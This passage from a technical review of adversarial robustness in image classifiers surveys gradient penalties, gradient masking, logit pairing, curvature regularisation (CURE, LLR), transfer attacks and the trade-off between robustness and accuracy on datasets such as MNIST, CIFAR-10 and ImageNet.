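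With the penalty, each training batch took slightly more than twice as long, compared with about twice as long for distillation and closer to three times as long for adversarial training. The penalty therefore saved less than a third of the time per batch over adversarial training, and the total saving may have been smaller, since strongly penalised networks took more batches to reach high clean accuracy. Wong and colleagues estimate that FGSM training only doubles the time, probably because their version doesn't also train on the clean pictures. The saving over PGD training would be much larger, but Ross and Doshi-Velez did not test PGD training.

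### The study with eleven people

If penalised networks have more meaningful gradients, the pictures that fool them should look more like the wrong class. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested this by showing 11 people 30 altered digits each, ten for each of a normal, a distilled and a penalised network. Every altered digit had made its network predict the intended wrong digit. Without knowing the original digit, participants entered the most plausible and second most plausible label, or "N/A" if no label seemed plausible.

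The MNIST pictures came from JSMA, an attack that changes one or two pixels at a time, choosing those that most favour the target class. The SVHN pictures came from TGSM repeated for ten steps.

| Judgement | Penalised network | Normal network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: target most plausible | 16.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| SVHN: target most plausible | 46.3% | 40.0% | 1.7% |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 41.8% | 26.0% | 23.5% |
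| SVHN: mistake reasonable | 81.5% | 63.3% | 25.4% |

The p-values for the difference in unreasonable mistakes between the normal and penalised networks were 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. The percentages come from a small sample. Eleven people each judged ten pictures per network, which gives 110 judgements per network across the two datasets. The MNIST percentages are consistent with 9 out of 55 for the penalised network and 1 out of 50 for the normal one.

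The "reasonable" figures are also less favourable than they look, because they include pictures that people found unrecognisable. An attack that only made the digit unrecognisable would score well on this measure.

Some of the difference on MNIST may also come from how much JSMA changed the pictures, not from the quality of the changes. JSMA keeps changing pixels until the network predicts the target or the attack reaches its maximum distortion, so a network that is harder to fool will tend to get more heavily altered pictures. On SVHN, where the attack ran for the same number of steps on every network, the penalised network's lead in the "most plausible" row was only 6.3 percentage points. People also chose the target as most plausible for 40% of the normal network's SVHN pictures, so these changes were not the imperceptible kind that makes adversarial examples worrying.

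The written comments were consistent with the numerical results. Participants called many of the penalised network's pictures convincing and described the other networks as easily fooled by "spurious noise". Ross and Doshi-Velez called the study a pilot, and it is best read as one. Its largest gap is that it included no adversarially trained networks, so it can't support Ross's later statement that adversarial training does not make a network's adversarial examples more interpretable.

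Later experiments cast doubt on that statement. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), small changes computed from adversarially trained networks strongly disrupted how people sorted photographs into nine categories. Evidently, gradient penalties are not the only way to get convincing adversarial examples. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that common attacks on CIFAR-10 often fooled people too. This supports Ross and Doshi-Velez's complaint about accuracy, because a network's answer can be counted as wrong even when people would give the same one.

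A network can make some humanlike mistakes without categorising pictures as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes a test with 60 participants and pictures synthesised so that pairs of networks disagreed about them. For each of four networks, agreement with human judgements was no better than chance on the pictures generated to target it, although the participants' judgements were highly predictable from one another.

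### Gradient pictures compared by eye

The evidence for interpretability, in the sense of sensible saliency maps, was visual. Ross and Doshi-Velez displayed the gradients of all the networks side by side and found those of the penalised networks smoother and more intuitive. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks looked slightly better than those of normal ones, "but not nearly to the same degree". Ross and Doshi-Velez said they could make no quantitative claim.

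A somewhat stronger observation comes from varying λ on SVHN. As the penalty grew, the gradient maps tended to become clearer when accuracy under FGSM rose. This could be because noisy maps and vulnerability have a common cause, or because the penalty affects each separately. No one checked whether the clearer maps helped people predict the network's behaviour or find its errors. Ross wrote that a larger and more rigorous study, including adversarial training and other attacks, would be needed to show that penalised networks are right for better reasons.

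### Attacks made on robust networks

Pictures made to fool the penalised networks fooled all the others about equally well. On SVHN, no network withstood them, not even the one trained with both defences. An attacker without access to a target network could therefore train a penalised network as a substitute, make pictures that fool it, and use them on the target.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested the idea directly in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* They trained source networks on CIFAR-10 in different ways, attacked them with PGD, and counted how often the resulting images fooled other networks. The table gives the success rates against two ordinary targets, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121.

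| Training of the source | VGG-16, 4/255 | DenseNet-121, 4/255 | VGG-16, 8/255 | DenseNet-121, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.3% | 70.7% | 71.4% | 93.0% |
| Adversarial | 50.3% | 65.3% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 55.6% | 63.7% | 93.2% | 96.9% |
| Jacobian penalty | 65.8% | 84.1% | 91.3% | 97.7% |

The gradient penalty usually makes a better source, though not for DenseNet-121 at the smaller limit. Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by the source's smoothness, meaning low curvature of the loss, and its similarity to the target, measured as the cosine of the angle between their gradients. Gradient penalties make the source smoother. Adversarial training does too, but mostly at small perturbation limits, and similarity keeps falling as the limit increases. Transfer should therefore improve with a little adversarial training and get worse with a lot.

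Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, had already found this rise and fall on ImageNet. They made targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 (the source) and tried them on an Xception network (the target). The attacks succeeded 45.9% of the time with an ordinary source, 77.2% with a source trained against l2 changes of 0.1, and 56.1% with one trained against changes of 1. The researchers suspect that very robust sources do not use the fragile features that ordinary targets use, so attacks made on these sources do not change those features. Against adversarially trained targets, the success rate kept rising as the source became more robust.

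In *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025), Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa presented the transferability of attacks made on adversarially trained networks as a paradox of the defence. They trained 36 network designs on ImageNet and tested some of them as sources and targets of attacks. Adversarially trained targets had 13.16% accuracy on attack images made on adversarially trained sources, compared with 48.09% on those made on ordinary sources. The difference was much smaller for ordinary targets, at 26.58% and 32.88%. Their explanation, which resembles the 2017 hypothesis, is that robust networks rely on meaningful parts of the object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, and that other networks use these parts too. The evidence for it is again a visual comparison of saliency maps.

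A larger comparison contradicts the result for undefended targets. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks on 181 networks and found that attackers do best when the source and target are both defended or both undefended. Against undefended ImageNet targets, undefended sources lowered accuracy by 25.05 percentage points more than the best defended source did. Defended sources did better against defended targets, by as little as 1.71 points on ImageNet.

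Differences in training strength may explain part of the disagreement. Awad and colleagues trained their networks against changes of only 2/255, whereas Fenaux and colleagues took their defended networks from a public benchmark that tests ImageNet networks at 4/255. The attacks also had different limits, 16/255 in the first study and 4/255 in the second. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that untargeted attacks at 16/255 can succeed by spoiling the picture for every network. This effect can't fully explain the gap between 13.16% and 48.09%, because the limit and the targets were the same for both figures, but changes made on robust sources may damage the visible object more.

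Among networks trained with gradient penalties, the more robust ones don't always produce more transferable adversarial examples either. Ross trained larger networks on CIFAR-10, and those with an l1 penalty tended to withstand white-box FGSM better than those with an l2 penalty, but adversarial examples made on them tended to transfer less well.

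## 2018 to 2019: stronger attacks and penalties on curvature

### Gradient masking and the re-testing of defences

A gradient penalty lowers the slope of the loss at the training pictures, but adversarial examples lie a short distance away. Suppose a picture could change in only one dimension, and plot a two-class network's loss against the size of the change. The loss is 0.1 at the picture itself and stays almost flat for two brightness levels on either side. Three levels to the right, it has risen past 0.69, where the network changes its answer, so an adversarial example exists within a perturbation limit of 4/255. The slope at the picture is still close to zero, so a gradient penalty would be too, and an attacker who measures the slope there learns little about which way to go. In one dimension the attacker could try both sides, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and random tries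 would probably miss the steep rise.

This is gradient masking, and in 2018 it turned out to be common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no formal proofs. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

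In most of these cases the masking came from the design of the defence and not from training. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients and describe three forms, each with its own attack:

- Some defences contain an operation without a useful derivative. The attacker runs the real operation forward but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Others change the picture or the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
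- A few run a long optimisation on the picture before classifying it, and the gradient shrinks or explodes on its way back through the loop. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid the loop.

Thermometer encoding is an example of the first form. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. As a pixel gets brighter, the row stays the same and then jumps, like the flat stretch and the cliff above. Under the inventors' attack, their network kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity limit of 0.031, about 8/255. A new attack that replaced the jumps with ramps when computing the gradient reduced this to 0%. The encoding had seemed to give 80% accuracy when combined with adversarial training, but the new attack reduced that to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training kept without the encoding.

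The two defences without masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training. None of the nine defences penalised the input gradient, so the study is not direct evidence against such penalties. But it gave researchers reason to be suspicious of small gradients, and those who proposed a penalty now had to show that the robustness it produced was real.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs to check for:

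- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step ones.
- Attacks without access to the network succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- Attacks fail on some pictures even with no perturbation limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not.
- Raising the perturbation limit does not raise the success rate.

Many researchers then treated the absence of these signs as proof of robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned.

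Even a standard PGD attack on an ordinary-looking network can fail. Croce and Hein blame its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy. One CIFAR-10 network in their tests had 81.30% clean accuracy and still had 79.67% under their cross-entropy attack, but only 41.16% under an attack with a different loss. The network's scores were so large that the computer rounded most of the gradient to zero. When Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant, which changes none of the answers, PGD worked much better. Their alternative loss is

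DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Rescaling the scores leaves this loss unchanged, so overconfidence no longer hides a network's weakness from the attack. The second of AutoAttack's four attacks uses a version of it.

For 8 of the 49 networks in the re-evaluation, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 30 percentage points below the published figure. The most robust networks used variants of adversarial training. AutoAttack has since become the common test of robustness. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

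### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Logit pairing is the clearest case of a cheap penalty that failed. The logits are a network's class scores before the softmax. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term that pulls the logits f(x) and f(x′) of two pictures together:

λ · L(f(x), f(x′))

Here L measures how far apart the two lists of logits are, for instance by the sum of squared differences. They used the idea in three ways:

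- Adversarial logit pairing compares a picture with an adversarial version of itself. The full loss, which *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) writes out, also trains on a mixture of clean and adversarial pictures, so the method still needs an attack for every batch.
- Clean logit pairing compares two different unaltered pictures.
- Logit squeezing drops the pairs and penalises the size of the logits.

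Clean logit pairing began as a control experiment to show what pairing does without adversarial training. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), its apparent success was a surprise and led to logit squeezing. Kannan and colleagues presented adversarial logit pairing as the best defence yet against PGD. They described clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, which don't use attacks during training, as "competitive defenses at significantly reduced cost".

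Two papers challenged these claims within a few months. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network trained with adversarial logit pairing. They used the threat model its inventors had chosen, in which the attacker aims at a particular wrong class. Under this attack, the network classified 0.6% of the pictures correctly. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing made the attacker's search harder without making the network more robust. In their tests, adversarial logit pairing did seem to help in some cases, particularly when combined with adversarial training, but much less than its inventors had claimed. They also found that the result of a PGD test depended heavily on the attack's settings.

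A penalty on the logits can fall without any gain in robustness. If training divides all the logits by ten, the sum of their squares falls to a hundredth. But the gap between the top two logits and the gradients of the logits both fall to a tenth, so their ratio, a linear estimate of the distance to the nearest mistake, stays the same. The pairing term can fall in the same way, since shrinking all the logits also brings any two sets of them closer together. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) accordingly treats adversarial logit pairing as partly a penalty on the size of the logits.

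### The term that a gradient penalty ignores

The tangent approximation behind gradient penalties stops at the first derivative. The next term in the expansion contains the curvature:

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·r + ½ rᵀHr

As before, g is the input gradient. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to each pair of input values. The term rᵀHr is positive if the loss curves upwards along r. An exact gradient penalty penalizes only g.

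How much does the last term matter? Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated this for two classes. Let c be the amount by which the loss has to rise before the network changes its answer, and let ν be the largest curvature in any direction. If the gradient points in that direction, the smallest l2 change that fools the network is

‖r*‖ = (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

If the gradient points elsewhere, this is a lower bound. The table gives the distance for c = 0.5, in arbitrary units.

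| Size of the gradient | No curvature | Curvature 1 | Curvature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Without curvature, reducing the gradient from 1 to 0.1 makes the network ten times harder to fool. With a curvature of 10, the same reduction increases the distance needed to fool it only from 0.23 to 0.31, and removing the gradient completely adds almost nothing. This last case, with no gradient but high curvature, is a milder version of the cliff in the one-dimensional picture. A network with a gradient of 0.1 and a curvature of 10 is easier to fool than one with a gradient of 1 and no curvature, even though its gradient penalty would be much lower.

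In real networks the gradient points roughly towards high curvature. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.43 between the two directions in an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. For two random directions, the cosine would be about 0.02.

The fine-tuning also made the loss much less curved, and simple attacks then worked almost as well as complicated ones. At 4/255, the fine-tuned network had 61.0% accuracy under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD-20, which had reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero. This can be reconciled with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, if one distinguishes slope from curvature. A linear loss with a steep slope is easy to raise, as they said, but one with a gentle slope stays low all the way to the perturbation limit, whereas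 a curved loss that starts with a gentle slope may steepen before reaching it.

### CURE: comparing gradients at two points

Low curvature in adversarially trained networks could be a side effect of something else that makes them robust. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues left out the adversarial examples and penalised curvature directly. They called the method curvature regularization, or CURE. It compares the input gradient at two points, along one chosen direction per picture:

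1. Compute the input gradient g at the picture x.
2. Take its signs and scale them to length one: z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖₂.
3. Move a fixed distance h along z and compute the gradient there.
4. Add γ · ‖∇ₓℓ(x + hz) − ∇ₓℓ(x)‖² to the loss, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The distance h must not be too small, or the comparison would usually miss the jumps in a ReLU network's gradients.

CURE does not search for a perturbation, but it comes close, because its second point lies in exactly the direction of an FGSM step from x. Training does not try to classify that point correctly. It only penalizes the difference between the gradient there and the gradient at x.

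Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained existing CIFAR-10 networks with the penalty for 20 more epochs and tested them with PGD-20 at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 0.0% to 41.4% for the larger WideResNet and from 0.0% to 36.3% for the ResNet-18, compared with 45.8% and 43.7% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy was lower than with adversarial training for the WideResNet (83.1% compared with 87.3%) but slightly higher for the ResNet-18 (81.2% compared with 79.4%).

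Unlike logit squeezing, CURE remained robust under stronger attacks. PGD with 100 steps lowered the large network's accuracy only to 41.1%. SPSA, which doesn't use the network's gradients, lowered it to 44.5%. The gradient attack was therefore stronger, as it should be when gradients aren't masked. In a later evaluation with AutoAttack, the large network had 38.50% accuracy and the small one 33.70%, both less than three points below the published figures. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% in the same test. Training with a penalty instead of attacks had thus given real robustness at the usual perturbation limit for CIFAR-10, though less than adversarial training did.

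The time saved is harder to judge. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count two backward passes to compute the penalty, compared with around ten for a strong attack. The penalty consists of gradients, so differentiating it requires double backpropagation, which this count seems to leave out. The count also excludes the time spent training the initial network.

On SVHN, the changes that fooled the CURE network made digits look like the wrong class, as Ross and Doshi-Velez had reported for gradient penalties. This is also relevant to interpretability, but the evidence is again a handful of examples judged by eye.

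### Local linearity regularisation: searching for the worst error

CURE measures the curvature in one direction, and the loss may bend more sharply in another. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, looked for the place within the perturbation limit where the tangent is most wrong. Their measure is

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·g|

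which is zero if the loss is exactly linear within the limit. (This γ has nothing to do with the weight in CURE.) No allowed perturbation δ can change the loss by more than |δ·g| + γ(ε, x). Training therefore minimises

ℓ(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · |δ*·g|

where δ* is the perturbation with the largest error, and λ and μ are weights. To find δ*, the training program starts from a random point within the limit, takes several gradient steps that increase the error, and projects the result back after each step. This is the loop of PGD with a different goal, so local linearity regularisation (LLR) is a worst-case penalty. It doesn't dispense with the search. It makes the search shorter.

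Qin and colleagues also showed that the two penalty terms overlap. For the cross-entropy, a loss that is nearly linear around a confidently and correctly classified picture must also have a small slope there, roughly

|δ·g| ≤ √(2γ(ε, x)/p)

where p is the probability of the correct class. This may be why CURE works without a separate penalty on the gradient. In practice the gradient term still helped LLR. Leaving it out lowered robust accuracy from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.00% to 41.30% on ImageNet.

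Their CIFAR-10 comparison is unusually useful because they trained every method themselves, with the same architecture and a smooth activation function. The table gives accuracies for one WideResNet under perturbations of up to 8/255. FGSM-20 takes 20 steps, while the Multi-Targeted attack targets each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random starts.

| Training | Clean | FGSM-20 | Multi-Targeted |
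|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

CURE is 8.2 points behind adversarial training under the weaker attack, but only 3.4 points behind under the stronger one. Much of adversarial training's lead therefore came from the weaker attack's limitations, and Qin and colleagues suspect that adversarial training may also cause some masking. CURE also did far better here than its published version, which scored 37.57% under the same attack. Qin and colleagues attribute the improvement in all their retrained baselines largely to a better learning-rate schedule. CURE's results matter more than LLR's win in judging whether a penalty can replace the search.

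A larger LLR network had 52.81% accuracy under the Multi-Targeted attack and 52.84% under AutoAttack. It was the only one of the 49 networks in Croce and Hein's main comparison for which AutoAttack did not give a lower accuracy than the published figure.

LLR needs fewer steps than adversarial training, because adversarial training with a short search for adversarial examples teaches the network to resist only short searches. Qin and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 PGD steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and accuracy under the Multi-Targeted attack was 0.0%, because the loss had become so jagged that two steps could not find the adversarial examples. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. An LLR network trained with two steps and only the γ term had 44.50% robust accuracy and 90.46% clean accuracy, but with one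 step LLR also failed, at 1.60% robust accuracy. The one-step failure of adversarial training is now known as catastrophic overfitting, and later researchers tried to prevent it by aligning the gradients at nearby points.

On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with two steps reached 47.0% accuracy under an untargeted attack on 1,000 pictures, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with thirty steps. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 72.7% compared with 69.2%. On 128 specialised processor cores, LLR took 7 hours and adversarial training took 36. This fivefold speedup depends on the choice of thirty steps, however. On CIFAR-10, going from four steps to sixteen had added only 0.2 points. Qin and colleagues argue that ImageNet needs many steps to avoid masking, but they report no adversarial training run with fewer steps.

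At a perturbation limit of 16/255, LLR lost its advantage. Its clean accuracy fell to 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for an adversarially trained network, and both networks had just over 6% accuracy under attack. Qin and colleagues doubt that this limit makes sense, because the changes were visible and even erased the kerb beside a bobsled.

### The finite-difference penalty

By 2019, gradient penalties had not matched multi-step adversarial training, and double backpropagation made them awkward to use on large networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez had complained that some software could not compute second derivatives for every operation. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) replaced double backpropagation with a difference between two losses.

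They began by working out what a gradient penalty would need in order to protect a picture. They used a loss that is negative whenever the answer is right: the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. Let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which this loss can exceed its tangent within a distance ε of any picture. Then no change smaller than ε can fool the network on x if

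(−ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖g‖* ≥ ε

where the star again marks the dual norm. The correct class must therefore lead by a wide margin, the gradient must be small, and the tangent must be accurate. Ordinary training takes care of the margin and the penalty takes care of the gradient. Accuracy of the tangent is the condition that fails in gradient masking. In practice ω can only be estimated, so the inequality gives a rough indication and not a guarantee.

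For attacks limited in the l2 norm, each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient g and scale it to length one: d = g/‖g‖₂.
2. Treat d as a constant from here on, so that training does not differentiate through it.
3. Compute the loss at x and at x + hd, with h = 0.01.
4. Add λ · ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h)² to the loss.

For l-infinity attacks, d is the vector of the gradient's signs, scaled the same way. Since the penalty now contains losses instead of gradients, ordinary backpropagation is enough. On CIFAR-10 networks, this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

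The approximation error turns out to be useful. Expanding the loss to the second order gives

(ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h ≈ ‖g‖₂ + (h/2) · dᵀHd

so the penalty also grows if the loss bends upwards along d. An exact gradient penalty has no such term. Like CURE, the method looks at one nearby point and involves no search.

Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with PGD and three other attacks, and counted the most successful attack on each image. They chose two of the other three because those attacks do not rely on local gradients. The table gives the resulting accuracies under l-infinity limits and the training time on one graphics card. Adversarial training used seven steps.

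| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, limit 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% | 5.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.2 |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as slightly better than the penalty, by about five points. At 8/255, that figure holds only for the network adversarially trained for the smaller limit, 2/255, which beats the stronger penalty in every accuracy column. The network trained for 8/255 beats the stronger penalty by 12.7 points at that limit, but gives up more than seven points of clean accuracy. The penalty provides most of the robustness of adversarial training at small limits in about half the training time.

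The robustness does not seem to come from masking. In l2 tests, the stronger penalty reduced the average gradient from 3.05 to 0.35 and the estimate of ω(0.5) from 1.80 to 0.02. Adversarial training for 8/255 gave about the same values. Finlay and Oberman also used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and can certify that no change below a given size alters the majority answer. For l2 changes of up to 0.5, smoothing certified correct answers for 37% of pictures with the penalised network and 8% with the undefended one. Two networks trained specifically for smoothing reached 43% and 57%.

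Finlay and Oberman also trained ImageNet networks on four consumer graphics cards. Training with the stronger penalty took 34 hours, compared with 20 for ordinary training. The penalty lowered clean top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the five highest scores, from 93.06% to 89.74%. Under attacks of size 2/255, it raised top-5 accuracy from 9.79% to 47.21%, but at 8/255 accuracy was only 4.07%. Finlay and Oberman had no adversarially trained ImageNet network to compare with, because training one would have taken too long.

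## 2018 to 2026: what robustness costs in accuracy and computing time

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and penalties have both lowered clean accuracy. In Finlay and Oberman's tests, adversarial training at 8/255 lowered it by 12 points. Researchers disagree about whether the images make some loss unavoidable or better training could prevent it.

### One strong feature against many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

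- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- The weak features x₂ to x_{d+1} are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

With p = 0.95, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. If there are 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

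An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06, or 2η, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This moves their average to −0.03y, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 0.1%. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature still has 95% accuracy.

Combining the features differently cannot remove the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

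The reason is that when an attacker shifts the weak features of an input whose strong feature is correct, the result looks exactly like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such inputs make up 5% of the clean data. A classifier with only 1% errors must get at least four fifths of them right, which means following the weak features against the strong one. It therefore gets at least four fifths of these attacked inputs wrong. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the data distribution rather than the sample size.

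A gradient penalty would have the same limit. To produce a typical score of 1, a linear classifier needs either a weight of 1 on the strong feature or weights adding up to 33 on the weak ones. An l1 penalty on the gradient of the score adds up the sizes of the weights, so it favours the strong feature, which gives 95% accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found something similar with linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training, without attacks, gave a robust classifier when it used only the pixels that correlated fairly well with the label. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

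### Are real pictures like the example?

One early comparison suggested that they are. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet networks, aiming at the class that each network considered least likely. More accurate networks tended to need smaller changes. The fitted formula for the l-infinity size of the change is

size = (4.3 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 8.5) / 100

which gives about 0.046 for a network with 60% accuracy and 0.016 for one with 80%. The proposed explanation is that telling similar classes apart, such as breeds of dog, requires sensitivity to small differences. But the 18 networks also differed in design, so the formula doesn't show that accuracy itself made them fragile.

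Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the data do not require a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They measured the l-infinity distance from each picture to the nearest training picture of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances, on a scale where the full brightness range is 1. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

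| Data | Smallest distance, test pictures | Smallest distance, training pictures | Usual perturbation limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. In every row the distance is more than twice the limit, so an attacker can't move a picture even halfway to one of another class.

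Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. It measures the distance from a picture to each class and picks the nearest class. A correctly labelled picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Moving the picture changes each distance by no more than the picture moves, so the classifier's scores, which are these distances, are smooth. After a move of less than r, the picture is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

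They replied that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' example are not separated in this sense. A normal distribution extends indefinitely, so the two classes overlap. The theorem also applies only when the attacker can move each weak feature by the full distance between the class means.

This is a fair description of the example, but the measurements on real pictures can't rule out a similar overlap. In the version with 10,000 weak features, two random inputs from opposite classes will almost always differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, which is over eighty times the attacker's limit of 0.06. So a finite sample from the example would easily pass the same distance test, even though no classifier for it is both robust and 99% accurate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine the underlying distribution. Their perfect classifier also needs the distance to every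 possible picture of a class, including pictures nobody has taken.

Their training experiments are more informative about where accuracy is lost. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.031, about 8/255. "Robust" means accuracy under the PGD-10 attack.

| Training | Clean, training pictures | Clean, test pictures | Robust, training pictures | Robust, test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
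| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 94.90% | 80.74% | 25.26% | 21.32% |
| LLR | 100.00% | 91.44% | 26.55% | 22.05% |
| Adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |

The adversarially trained network is both accurate and robust on the pictures it was trained on, but loses half of its robust accuracy on new ones. This drop shows that the problem is generalisation. The training figures don't prove that a network could do as well on new pictures, because memorising the training set could produce them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also says the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

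The gradient penalty has a different problem, because its network is not robust even on the training pictures. It also lowered clean accuracy by 13 points and reached 21% robust accuracy. Better tuning would probably have helped. Finlay and Oberman's penalty gave almost twice the robust accuracy at a similar limit and lowered clean accuracy by less than five points, and LLR did more than twice as well in its inventors' own tests. Yang and colleagues say they were not trying to get the best performance out of any method.

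If poor generalisation causes the loss of accuracy, standard remedies should reduce it. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES network on SVHN from 54.37% to 62.41% and its clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.66% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the benefit was smaller, and dropout did not improve the robust accuracy of adversarial training. At least part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy therefore comes from the training method, though nobody has shown that all of it does.

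### TRADES and the two parts of robust error

Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES around the conflict instead of trying to remove it. They split the robust error, the share of pictures that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of pictures that the network gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, so a small change can move them across it.

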